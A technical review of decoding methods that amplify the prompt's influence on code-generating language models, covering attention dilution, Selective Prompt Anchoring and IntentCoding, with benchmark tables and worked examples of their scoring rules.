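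The researchers ran five code-generation models on all 164 HumanEval problems and tracked the prompt's share of the model's attention over the first 400 tokens of code. They read the attention weights from the model's last layer and, as a check, measured how strongly each earlier token affected the output. The prompt's share fell on both measures as the code grew longer.

Some of this fall occurs because the code gets longer. If a model gave every token the same weight, a 150-token prompt would receive 60% of the attention after 100 tokens of code and 27% after 400. The falling share is a problem only if the model gets too little information from the prompt.

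As evidence of harm, Tian and Zhang compared the lengths of programs that passed and failed the tests on LiveCodeBench. These are the average lengths in tokens:

| Difficulty | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 294 | 418 |
| Medium | 475 | 664 |
| Hard | 400 | 784 |
| All | 390 | 622 |

The paper treats dilution as a hypothesis about why code fails, but the conference slides say that these lengths "confirm" that dilution is harmful. That claim is too strong, because harder problems also need longer programs. Splitting the problems into three difficulty levels removes only part of this effect. Programs that passed on hard problems were shorter than those that passed on medium ones, which suggests that the models mostly solved the hard problems that had short solutions.

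*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) shows that length can be misleading. On a set of mathematics problems, models failed more often when the prompt was longer (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match) and when the reference solution was longer (0.32). The models never saw the reference solutions, so these couldn't have diluted their attention. The second correlation more likely arises because harder problems have longer solutions.

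A better test compares answers to the same question. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers to each mathematics question from two small reasoning models. Across all questions in the harder of two sets, wrong answers were more than twice as long as right ones. Among answers to the same question, accuracy was highest for the shortest, second-shortest or fourth-shortest answer, depending on the model and question set, and lower for the longest. Long answers are therefore more often wrong even when difficulty is equal, but the errors might cause the length, since a model that has made a mistake may keep writing.

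*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as text was added to the input, even when the models could find all the relevant information. Performance also fell when the added tokens were hidden from the models' attention.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length was the cause. Hiding tokens leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and models never encounter such gaps in training. In Liu's test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of text. Visible neutral filler barely reduced its accuracy, but hiding the same filler lowered accuracy by 46 points. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some giving a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

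Across five small models, the attention remaining on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly they did, while length explained at most 8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this is also a correlation. Padding with blank space also hurt one model on multiple-choice questions, so length may still matter for reasoning.

If Liu's result carries over to programming, a few hundred tokens of code should do little harm unless they conflict with the request, which they sometimes will. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model treats its own earlier code as correct, so it tends to build on an irrelevant line once it has written one. The fall in attention is well documented, but the idea that it contributes to failed programs is still a plausible guess.

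### Masking the text and scaling the difference

At each step, the method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which mask embeddings replace the chosen words. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and a mask embedding stands for a blank. The blanks keep the rest of the prompt and the code in their original positions. Deleting the words would shift everything after them, which could itself change the logits.

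Tian and Zhang write *F*(ω) for the logits the model would produce if the chosen text had ω times its normal influence. *F*(1) is the ordinary run and *F*(0) is the run with the text masked. A Taylor series describes a curve by its value, slope and curvature at one point, here ω = 0:

$$F(\omega) = F(0) + \omega F'(0) + \frac{\omega^2}{2} F''(0) + \dots$$

They keep only the first two terms and estimate the slope *F*′(0) as the difference between the two runs:

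$$F(\omega) \approx F(0) + \omega\,[F(1) - F(0)]$$

This is the guidance formula with γ = ω, so the strength α is ω − 1. Sanchez and colleagues had derived the same expression from Bayes' rule.

The approximation assumes that the logits change linearly as the influence of the text grows from nothing to normal and beyond, but neural networks are not linear in this way. Suppose the true curve also contains a term *b*ω². The straight line still matches the curve at ω = 0 and ω = 1, where the model actually runs, but elsewhere it is off by *b*ω(ω − 1). This error is 0.31*b* at ω = 1.25 and 2*b* at ω = 2, so the approximation is better justified for mild amplification than for strong amplification.

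Tian and Zhang considered adding the curvature term but found that this would still give a weighted combination of the same two sets of logits, since two runs provide too few points to fit a curve. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on its results.

As with classifier-free guidance, the difference between the two runs probably shrinks as the answer grows. A fixed ω would then correct the logits least near the end of a program, even though the correction should be largest there because attention to the prompt is lowest.

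### Up to 12.9 points on HumanEval

Tian and Zhang tested six code models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding for the main results, so the gains can't come from a lower temperature. The largest gain was on HumanEval, where DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B went from solving 75.6% of the 164 problems to 88.5%, or about 21 more problems.

Two of the paper's examples show the kind of mistake the method can fix. CodeLlama's code ignored the word "upper" in a task about upper-case vowels, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's code sorted a list by the names of numbers instead of their values. With anchoring, both models wrote code that followed the description.

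In the main experiment, the model first writes a program in the normal way, and the benchmark's own test cases check it. Anchoring produces a second program only if the first one fails. A problem counts as solved if either program passes, so anchoring cannot lower the score. The ordinary model gets only one attempt.

Tian and Zhang also report results with anchoring on for every problem, which is how it would have to run without test cases. The last two columns below come from comparing their two sets of results, assuming that each model used the same ω in both. All figures are percentages of HumanEval problems:

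| Model | No anchoring | Only after a failure | Always on | Repaired | Broken when always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono, 350M | 15.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 66.4 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 75.6 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 33.6 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| StarCoder2, 15B | 67.7 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33B | 81.7 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

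The average gain drops from 7.4 points to 4.7 when anchoring is always on. Always-on anchoring breaks roughly three correct programs for every eight it repairs. The 4.7-point gain under greedy decoding is still larger than any gain Sanchez and colleagues found on HumanEval, though they tested different models and used sampling.

The always-on gains are smaller on other benchmarks, averaging 2.9 points on MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, and 0.9 points on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve more complex instructions and many software libraries. No model scored lower on any of these full benchmarks, but DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B gained nothing on MBPP+, the version of MBPP with extra tests.

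When tests are available, a second attempt is reasonable, but a fair evaluation compares anchoring with other ways of using that attempt. Tian and Zhang compared it with Self-Debugging, which shows the model its failed program and asks for a correction. Anchoring gained 7.7 points on average and took 9.8 seconds per task, while Self-Debugging gained 4.2 points and took 27.3 seconds. The ordinary model took 7.7 seconds. A simpler control would be to sample a second program from the ordinary model whenever the first one fails. Some of those programs would pass too, so part of the 7.4-point gain may come from trying again.

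In beam search, using amplified logits to rank partial programs didn't improve results, which Tian and Zhang attribute to extra noise among the less likely tokens. When they used the amplified logits only to propose candidates and ranked the partial programs by the original probabilities, pass@10 rose by 3.4 points on average.

### Longer prompts, larger gains

Tian and Zhang also sorted the HumanEval problems by prompt length into three equal groups, with anchoring always on. The average pass@1 of the six models was:

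| Prompt length | No anchoring | Gain with anchoring | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74.3% | 1.1 points | 4% |
| Medium | 49.2% | 3.2 points | 6% |
| Long | 30.8% | 11.7 points | 17% |

Models fail more often on long prompts, so anchoring has more failures to remove there. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that it also removes a larger share of them. Tian and Zhang see this as evidence that the method works by countering dilution.

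Another explanation is that long descriptions contain more requirements that the model can overlook. The model's own code should, if anything, dilute a short prompt more than a long one, because less code is needed to outweigh it.

These averages also rest on small groups of about 55 problems per model, so one problem is worth 1.8 points. Anchoring lowered the score by one or two problems in three of the 18 combinations of model and prompt length. The biggest gain is 26.0 points, for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on long prompts. Without anchoring, that model's three groups average 52.3%, yet the paper reports a score of 66.4% on the whole of HumanEval. Its gains across the groups average 12.9 points, compared with 3.1 in the always-on results above. Equal groups from the same test can't produce both sets of numbers, which makes the 11.7-point average for long prompts less reliable.

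Tian and Zhang found a clearer pattern across tasks with the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B. Anchoring added 9.8 points on HumanEval, 1.1 on GSM8K's mathematics problems, and nothing on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They point out that a multiple-choice answer is too short to dilute attention to the question. That fits their theory, although such questions also contain few instructions that a model could stop following partway through its answer.

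### Choosing the strength

As ω increases from 1 (no anchoring), the score rises and then falls, so the user has to find the best value. Tian and Zhang split each benchmark into five separate parts and tuned ω on each, to see how much the best ω depended on the problems used for tuning.

The best ω was fairly stable for a given model but differed a lot between models. On HumanEval, it was between 1.50 and 1.65 in all five parts for CodeLlama, and between 1.00 and 1.10 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. In one part, the best value for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B was 1.00, which means no anchoring.

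An anchoring strength tuned for one model can be useless for another. With anchoring always on, a strength tuned on the same model and benchmark raised HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores by an average of 4.4 points. A strength tuned on MBPP raised them by 2.0 points, and one tuned on a different model lowered them by 0.3. CodeLlama's best setting, for example, would be far too strong for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B.

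For users who don't want to tune, Tian and Zhang recommend ω = 1.25 (α = 0.25 in the general formula), which they report improved results in all their settings. A moderate value like this avoids the worst mismatches but gains less than tuning. In their comparison with other methods, setting each model's strength to the average of its tuned values gained 5.0 points, compared with 7.7 for tuned strengths. *IntentCoding* (2026), which uses Selective Prompt Anchoring as a baseline, searched for the best ω instead of using a default.

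Tian and Zhang also propose varying the strength from token to token:

$$\omega_t = \lambda\,(1 - p_t)$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the ordinary model gives to token *t*, and λ sets the overall strength. In this version ω multiplies the difference between the two runs directly. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a fifth of the weight of a token with a probability of 0.5, so the method interferes less where the model is confident. But the formula gives the largest weights to the least likely tokens, so it doesn't replace a plausibility threshold.

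### Choosing the text

Besides the description and the first line of the function, a HumanEval prompt usually contains a few example tests. Tian and Zhang tried amplifying different combinations of these parts. They also used an existing dataset in which several programmers had marked the words they considered most important for solving each problem. The average gains on HumanEval were:

| Amplified text | Gain in pass@1 (points) |
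|---|---|
| Description only | 5.48 |
| Description and tests | 5.11 |
| Description and code | 4.87 |
| Description, code and tests | 4.76 |
| Words marked by programmers | 3.66 |

The description alone did best, but it beat the whole prompt by only 0.7 points, or about one problem per model. More surprisingly, the programmers' words trailed the description by 1.8 points here and did worse than every automatic choice on HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+.

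Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, so constant emphasis on a few of them can distract it. They also note that punctuation and spacing, which people wouldn't mark as important, help models keep track of structure. The way the method measures influence may also matter. If only a few words are masked, the model can often guess them from the rest of the sentence, so the runs with and without masking give similar logits and leave little to amplify. Masking the whole description removes those clues.

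### Later tests on other tasks and models

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, compared Selective Prompt Anchoring with a method of their own on newer models and on tasks other than programming. In CounterFact, the prompt gives an old and a new version of a fact, and the model should use the new one. In Bias in Bios, it must name a person's occupation from a biography that is partly irrelevant. The third task asks it to replace "he" and "she" with "they". Each cell shows the score without and with anchoring:

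| Model | CounterFact | Bias in Bios | Changing pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 → 65.2 | 79.8 → 68.0 | 93.1 → 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 → 69.3 | 76.1 → 37.0 | 98.0 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 → 84.2 | 85.2 → 57.9 | 98.4 → 91.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 → 93.9 | 89.9 → 48.0 | 41.3 → 76.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 → 93.8 | 91.3 → 46.9 | 93.9 → 86.4 |

Anchoring greatly improved every model's score on CounterFact, where the model has to favor one statement over another, but lowered every model's score on Bias in Bios. On pronouns, the task closest to following an instruction, it helped the one model that had done badly and hurt the four that already scored above 90%. Li, Niu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and a different ω might have avoided some of these losses. Even so, a poor match between task and settings can lower scores by 30 or 40 points.

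They also measured speed on prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. Anchoring took 5.87 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary model. Tian and Zhang had reported a 27% increase, but their average includes many problems that passed at the first attempt and did not need the second run.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), a thesis at York University in Canada, applied anchoring to secure programming, where a model may fail to follow a security requirement while generating a long program. The system first generates code normally, then retries only the failed tasks with both anchoring and an automatically improved prompt. With ten attempts per task, security scores improved by 20% to 33%. As in the main HumanEval experiment, the retry can't damage an answer that was already good, and the improved prompt accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

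In *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025), Tian and Zhang list two limits of their original method: a person has to choose the important text, and the strength stays the same throughout. Their new system has the model alternate between writing a step of a plan and carrying it out. While the model carries out a step, the system amplifies both the original question and that step, and it increases the strength when the model is less confident.

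The researchers tested this adaptive system on six models and six reasoning benchmarks. On two of the models, they also compared it with fixed anchoring on the question and with no anchoring. Fixed anchoring beat no anchoring in ten of the twelve model-benchmark pairs. Its largest drop was on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 53.2% to 48.0%. The adaptive system scored 55.5% there and beat fixed anchoring in all twelve pairs.

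## IntentCoding: how several strengths are combined into one choice

An amplification strength that suits one model can be useless for another, as the tuning results for Selective Prompt Anchoring show. IntentCoding tries six strengths at every token instead of settling on one, and passes the top-ranked token at each strength to a beam search. Zheng Fang and five colleagues, most of them at Peking University, described the method in *IntentCoding*, which appeared in July 2026 in the Findings volume of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

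Fang and colleagues built IntentCoding for programming requests that contain several constraints at once. In one of their examples, the request is for a function that takes a number *n* and returns a list of 41 integers, all of them at least *n*. CodeLlama's function returned a list of integers, but with the wrong length and values. Fang and colleagues believe that such a request usually shifts the model's logits in the right direction, but not far enough to change the chosen token.

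### From two runs to a few candidates

The method starts by making a second copy of the prompt with the instruction masked. At each step, the model processes both copies in one batch, each followed by the code written so far. Subtracting the masked logits from the full ones gives the instruction signal Δ(*v*) for every token *v*. As in classifier-free guidance, the method adds a multiple of this signal to the full-prompt logits, but it does so at six strengths:

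$$z_{\alpha}(v) = z_{\text{full}}(v) + \alpha\,\Delta(v), \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 1.0\}$$

The softmax turns each of the six sets of logits into probabilities *p*_α. From each set, the method keeps only the most probable token and its probability. Several strengths often produce the same top token, so the method groups them. If *S*(*v*) is the set of strengths at which *v* came first, the score of *v* is its average probability over those strengths:

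$$\bar{p}(v) = \frac{1}{|S(v)|} \sum_{\alpha \in S(v)} p_{\alpha}(v)$$

If token A ranks first at two strengths and token B at the other four, A's score is the average of two probabilities and B's is the average of four. Each scored token extends the partial program, and the beam search keeps the extensions with the highest totals. Fang and colleagues kept four partial programs at a time.

In pseudocode, with the most natural reading filled in where the paper is silent:

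```
beams = [(empty text, total 0)]

repeat until every text has ended or reached the length limit:
    candidates = []
    for each (text, total) in beams:
        if text has ended:
            add (text, total) to candidates
            continue

        # both runs go through the model in one batch
        z_full   = model(full prompt + text)
        z_masked = model(masked prompt + text)
        signal   = z_full - z_masked

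        found = empty table
        for alpha in 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0:
            p = softmax(z_full + alpha * signal)
            v = token with the highest p
            append p[v] to found[v]

        for each token v in found:
            score = average of found[v]
            add (text + v, total + log(score)) to candidates

    beams = the 4 candidates with the highest totals

return the text with the highest total
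```

The six sets of logits, one for each strength, all come from the same two runs of the model. The remaining work is addition and a softmax, which take little time by comparison. Most of the extra computation comes from processing the masked copy. With four partial programs, the model processes eight texts per step, while an ordinary beam search of the same width processes four.

### What the mask covers

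A script finds the instruction in each prompt by searching for text patterns. The part it masks differs between benchmarks, and so does the meaning of the signal.

On HumanEval, the mask covers the whole description of the function, including the example tests, which leaves little more than the function's name and inputs in the masked run. On IFEvalCode, a set of programming tasks with added rules about style, the mask covers only those rules. The rules in one prompt require variable names in a particular format, at least one lambda expression (a short unnamed function) and no more than 15 lines of code. The task stays visible in both runs, so the signal isolates the effect of the rules.

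On LiveCodeBench, the mask covers the problem statement but not the input and output descriptions or the samples. In Fang and colleagues' example, the mask hides the instruction to find which element of a list is the second largest, but the visible output section still describes the output as the position of the second-largest element. The model can infer most of the task from this, so there is less difference between its predictions with and without the mask to amplify.

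### The case of the four even numbers

Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a HumanEval task in which a function must determine whether a number *n* is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. DeepSeek-Coder correctly rejects odd values of *n*, then writes four nested loops that try combinations of numbers starting at 1. The function wrongly accepts 4, because 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Starting all four loops at 2 would fix this, because the smallest possible sum would then be 8, and every even number from 8 upwards is 2 + 2 + 2 plus another positive even number.

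The error therefore depends on whether the model writes "1" or "2" after the opening bracket. With the instruction masked, "1" has a value of 0.419 and "2" has 0.242. With the instruction visible, "1" falls to 0.407 and "2" rises to 0.359. The instruction closes most of the gap, but greedy decoding still picks "1".

*IntentCoding* labels these values as logits, but they look like probabilities. They all lie between 0 and 1, and differences this small between real logits would mean that the model had almost no preference. If they are probabilities, the guidance formula takes this form, before rescaling to a total of 1:

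$$p_{\alpha}(v) \propto p_{\text{full}}(v) \left( \frac{p_{\text{full}}(v)}{p_{\text{masked}}(v)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

To simplify, the calculation below puts all other tokens into a single bucket. The bucket holds 0.234 of the probability with the instruction and 0.339 without it. At α = 0.4, the formula gives 0.402 for "1", 0.420 for "2" and 0.202 for the bucket. These add up to 1.024, and dividing each by that sum gives the third row of the table.

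| α | "1" | "2" | All other tokens | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.407 | 0.359 | 0.234 | "1" |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.384 | 0.215 | "1" |
| 0.4 | 0.393 | 0.410 | 0.197 | "2" |
| 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.436 | 0.180 | "2" |
| 0.8 | 0.374 | 0.463 | 0.164 | "2" |
| 1.0 | 0.363 | 0.489 | 0.148 | "2" |

"1" scores 0.404, the average of its first two entries, and "2" scores 0.450, the average of its last four. With only one partial program in the beam, the method would therefore choose "2" and avoid the error.

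The choice flips at α = 0.30, regardless of the bucket, because the other tokens don't affect the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. If the figures really were logits, the choice would flip only slightly later, at α = 0.37, which is also between 0.2 and 0.4. The two scores, 0.404 and 0.450, do depend on the bucket. Splitting it into separate tokens can only increase those tokens' combined share, so both scores are upper limits.

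### One strength can outweigh five

The scoring formula divides by the number of strengths at which a token came first, rather than by all six, so coming first more often doesn't in itself raise a token's score. The formula therefore doesn't match Fang and colleagues' description of the rule as "favoring tokens that are robustly supported under varying degrees of intent amplification".

In an invented example, token A has a probability of 0.36 with the full prompt and token B has 0.16. The remaining 0.48 is spread thinly over many other tokens. With the instruction masked, A has 0.30, B has 0.05 and the others share 0.65. The instruction more than triples the probability of B and raises that of A by a fifth. In this example, amplification changes the probabilities of all the other tokens in the same proportion, so none of them ever comes first.

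A then leads at five of the six strengths, with probabilities of 0.360, 0.364, 0.363, 0.358 and 0.347. B leads only at α = 1.0, with 0.394. B still ranks higher, because its score is 0.394 and A's is 0.358.

Coming first more often can even lower a token's score. If B had also come first at α = 0.8, with a probability of 0.35, its score would have dropped from 0.394 to 0.372.

Two other rules would come closer to measuring robust support. One sums the same probabilities but always divides by six. The other averages each token's probability over all six strengths, whether or not the token came first. The table applies all three rules to the example above, the even numbers, and the earlier request for two words about the sea that do not begin with "The". The higher score in each pair is in bold.

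| Pair of tokens | Strengths at which each came first | IntentCoding's rule | Same sum, divided by six | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" and "2" | 2 and 4 | 0.404, **0.450** | 0.135, **0.300** | 0.387, **0.424** |
| "The" and "Deep" | 3 and 3 | **0.526**, 0.517 | **0.263**, 0.259 | **0.455**, 0.454 |
| A and B | 5 and 1 | 0.358, **0.394** | **0.299**, 0.066 | **0.354**, 0.269 |

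Lili Mou, one of Fang's co-authors, had earlier worked on *EBBS* (Wen, Shayegh and colleagues, 2024), which combines several routes for translating a sentence with the same model, such as directly from Italian to Dutch or through English. Each route produces its best partial translations. A candidate's score is the sum of the probabilities from all the routes that produced it, so each additional route raises the score.

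Wen and colleagues compared four scoring rules on Italian-to-Dutch translation, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Ordinary beam search on the direct route scored 25.33. Summing over the routes that proposed a candidate scored 26.10, counting those routes scored 25.84, and taking the highest single probability scored 25.81. Averaging over all routes, including those that had not proposed the candidate, scored 25.27. The differences are small and come from one language pair, but they suggest that averaging over all routes doesn't necessarily improve translation. The comparison did not include averaging over only the routes that proposed the candidate.

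That rule did badly in a different setting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many solutions to each mathematics problem and chose among the final answers. Choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total length-adjusted probability solved 74.1% of GSM8K. Choosing by the average instead of the total solved 22.1%, far below the 56.5% of greedy decoding. With averaging, a wrong answer that appeared only once could beat a correct answer that appeared many times, if its one solution had a high probability under the model.

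The damage in IntentCoding should be much smaller. It chooses among a handful of tokens, each of which is the model's first choice at some moderate strength, whereas dozens of sampled solutions can include many bad ones. Its beam search can also keep both candidates and choose between them after generating more tokens. The rule may even help here, because two tokens have equal probabilities at the strength where the lead changes, so their scores are often close. Dividing by six would give B less than a quarter of A's score, and the beam search might drop B before later tokens could show whether it was the better choice.

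### Does the rule lean towards high strengths?

The rule favors whichever strengths give their top token the highest probability. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in a simpler voting method for translation, which chose the word from the route with the most peaked distribution when the routes proposed different words.

Amplification often makes the distribution more peaked, as Sanchez and colleagues found with guidance. The top token at α = 1.0 will therefore often have a higher probability than the top token at α = 0, so the scores will tend to favour strong amplification. This may well be useful, because when Fang and colleagues tested single strengths, CodeLlama did best at 1.0 and Qwen2.5-Coder at 0.8, both near the top of the range.

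The example about the sea shows the opposite. The forbidden word "The" leads at strengths 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and "Deep" leads at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. "The" has a probability of 0.574 before any amplification, while "Deep" reaches only 0.559 at full strength. When the strengths are combined, "The" therefore wins by 0.526 to 0.517, even though any single strength above 0.5 would have rejected it.

Adding a seventh strength of 1.2 would raise the score of "Deep" to 0.538 and reverse the result. The method saves its user from tuning one number, but the result still depends on the chosen list of strengths.

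### What the beam receives

Ordinary beam search considers the whole vocabulary when extending each partial text. IntentCoding limits the search to at most six tokens per partial text, and often to just one.

The candidates always include the token that greedy decoding would pick, because the list of strengths includes 0. As α rises, each token's logit changes linearly, with the instruction signal as its slope. A token's logit can rise above another's only if its slope is greater, and it then stays higher for all larger α. Each token therefore has the highest logit over at most one unbroken range of strengths, and each new top token has a larger instruction signal than the one before it.

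A token that the instruction doesn't particularly favor can enter the beam only if it already comes first. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.45 and another 0.44, and the instruction affects both equally. Ordinary beam search would keep both, but IntentCoding would drop the second because it doesn't come first at any strength. If the instruction made no difference to any token in the program, all six strengths would give the same token at every step, and a beam of four would produce the same text as greedy decoding.

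The beam also fills slowly. Both an ordinary beam search and IntentCoding start from a single empty text. After the first token, an ordinary beam of width 4 has four partial texts, whereas IntentCoding has only as many as there are different leaders. It therefore behaves like greedy decoding until the strengths first disagree. Wen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own method, where a shared beam can have empty places if the routes propose too few candidates.

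The scores that enter the beam are not a probability distribution, because they don't have to add up to 1. They total 0.854 in the even-number example and 1.043 in the sea example. Each token's score also leaves out the strengths at which another token came first, which in all three examples above makes it higher than the token's average over all six strengths. A finished program's total is therefore a ranking score, not its log-probability under any single strength, and a program that passed through many disagreements between strengths isn't strictly comparable with one that passed through few.

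Even so, the beam can correct a poor first choice. In the sea example, a beam of width 2 would keep both "The" and "Deep". If amplification left the probabilities of the second word unchanged, "Deep blue" would score 0.517 × 0.85 = 0.44 and "The sea" would score 0.526 × 0.40 = 0.21. The beam would then choose "Deep blue", which follows the rule, even though "Deep" scored lower than "The". Ordinary beam search also returned "Deep blue", so the correction here comes from looking one word ahead.

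### Details the paper leaves open

A programmer reimplementing IntentCoding from the paper would have to guess several details, and the paper's preprint record doesn't link to any code.

The main text says that the method masks the model's attention to the instruction, which would hide those words from the model. But the prompts in the appendix still contain the instruction, with a marker before and after it. Fang and colleagues probably did hide the instruction, because if the model could read it, the signal would measure little more than the effect of the two markers. The paper's most basic gap is that it doesn't explain how the software turns the markers into hidden text.

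It's also unclear which numbers the beam search adds up. The paper says the search keeps the texts with the highest cumulative log-probabilities. It could be adding the logarithms of the ensemble scores, as in the pseudocode above, or the log-probabilities of the unamplified model. The choice may matter, since Tian and Zhang got better results in their own beam search when they ranked partial programs by the original probabilities.

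The paper also does not mention dividing totals by length, which affects whether the search prefers short programs. Wen and colleagues state that they divide by length.

The paper describes no plausibility threshold either. The limit of α = 1.0 offers some protection, because an absurd token needs a very large signal to come first at that strength, but it isn't a guarantee. If the leading token has a probability of 0.4 in both runs, a token with a probability of 0.001 would overtake it at α = 1.0 if masking the instruction cut that probability by a factor of more than 400. That token's score would then depend only on the strengths at which it came first, not on the other five. Rare tokens can show ratios of that size, as "NetMessage" did in contrastive decoding.

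### Amplifying a single constraint

The masked prompt doesn't have to hide the whole instruction. Fang and colleagues also tried masking one constraint and leaving the others visible in both runs. The signal then measures the effect of that constraint given all the rest:

$$\Delta_{\text{length}}(v) = z_{\text{all constraints}}(v) - z_{\text{all except length}}(v)$$

Everything after this step stays the same. A developer could use it when a model reliably returns a list of integers but keeps getting the length wrong.

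Fang and colleagues tested this on CodeConstraints, their own collection of requests like the one for 41 integers. In one experiment they masked the limit on the values, and in another the required length. Each time, all three models met the masked constraint more often than with greedy decoding. The paper doesn't discuss whether they met the other constraints less often. They might have, because amplification makes tokens that serve one requirement more likely at the expense of all other tokens, and the constraints left visible in both runs aren't amplified.

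Length and value are also the easiest constraints to isolate. If the sentence about length is removed, the model cannot infer the number 41 from the rest of the prompt. The other two kinds of constraint in the collection, data type and container type (such as a list or a set), are harder to isolate. In the printed example, "integers" also appears in the sentence about values, and "list" also appears in the sentence about length. If only the first mention were masked, the model could still infer what was missing, and the signal would be weak.

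Amplifying two constraints by different amounts would take a separate masked copy for each. The effects wouldn't simply add up, since a model's response to one constraint can depend on whether the other is masked.

### Averaging over several prompts

A method called M-Ped also runs several prompts in one batch and combines their predictions at every token. It has a different purpose and can't amplify anything. Guo, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *M-Ped*, give the model *n* versions of a request that all mean the same, and take the plain average of the resulting distributions:

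$$P(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(v \mid \text{prompt}_i)$$

The aim is to make the output depend less on any one wording. The prompts differ in length, so the program adds padding tokens at the start of the shorter ones. All the prompts then end at the same position, and the model can continue them together.

If one token ranks above another under every version of the prompt, it also ranks above it in the average. IntentCoding amplifies the difference between two runs, which can move scores outside the range of both, so it can choose a token that neither run ranks first. In the even-number example, "1" ranks first both with and without the instruction. Averaging the two runs gives 0.413 for "1" and 0.301 for "2", whereas amplifying the difference puts "2" first.

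Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that sampling from an average of several models' distributions is equivalent to picking one model at random for each token and sampling from that model alone. The same algebra applies to several prompts for one model. With two prompts, the program could toss a coin before each token to choose the only prompt it runs. M-Ped therefore produces text that switches at random between two wordings of a request, and neither wording has more influence than it would have by itself.

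The equivalence is exact only when the program samples from the whole distribution. Guo and colleagues mostly used nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail after averaging. A token that is plausible under one prompt but very unlikely under the other may then fall outside the nucleus, so averaging can filter out some of the oddities of a single wording.

Their gains on code are small. On HumanEval, they compared the original prompt with a version that opens with the remark "This is a good code." CodeLlama 7B had a pass@1 of 32.1% with the original, 30.7% with the remark and 33.1% with the average of both. Each figure is the mean of ten runs, and those with the original prompt ranged from 28.0% to 39.2%, so a gain of one point could easily be chance. The rise in pass@10 from 67.2% to 68.1% is more convincing, because those runs varied much less. A third prompt added almost nothing, and a fourth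 made the result slightly worse.

Averaging helped more in document translation. With nucleus sampling, the English-to-Chinese BLEU score rose from 17.4 with the better of the two prompts to 18.9 with the average. With beam search, it rose only from 18.4 to 18.5, and from English to German the average matched the better prompt.

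## IntentCoding against greedy, beam and nucleus decoding

Fang and colleagues compared IntentCoding with older decoding methods on four sets of programming problems. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench test whether a program works, while CodeConstraints and IFEvalCode test whether it follows stated rules. The main experiment used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. All three were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

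### Four easy rules at once

CodeConstraints is Fang and colleagues' own test. A script writes each problem by combining up to four kinds of constraint on what a function returns:

| Constraint | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | The type of each element | Integers |
| Container | A list, tuple or set | A set |
| Length | The exact number of elements | 99 |
| Value | A limit on each element | At least *n* |

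A program counts as correct only if it meets every constraint. The collection has 300 problems with two constraints, 100 with three and 100 with four. Fang and colleagues left out single-constraint problems because all major models solve them easily.

In one four-constraint problem, the function takes a number *n* and must return a set of 99 integers, all at least *n*. Greedy decoding produced a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, so both the values and the length are wrong. Beam search produced a function that returns the 100 numbers from *n* to *n* + 99, one more than required, followed by unrelated testing code. IntentCoding produced a correct function, which adds *n*, *n* + 1 and so on to a set until it holds 99 numbers.

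Accuracy falls steeply as the number of constraints grows. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek-Coder solved 93% of the problems with two constraints but only 23% of those with four. If the model met each constraint independently, a 93% success rate with two would imply about 86% with four.

A single difficult kind of constraint can't explain the fall either. If the script picks pairs evenly, half of the two-constraint problems include a length constraint, and the model would have solved 86% of those even if they contained all the failures. The difficulty seems to come from having to meet all the constraints together. The main experiment used only the 100 problems with four constraints.

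### Style rules, scored separately from correctness

*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 810 programming problems in eight programming languages, each with an English and a Chinese version. Separate programs check whether the code works and whether it follows the style rules. In Python, GPT-4o's code worked for 45.7% of the English problems and followed the rules for 36.2%.

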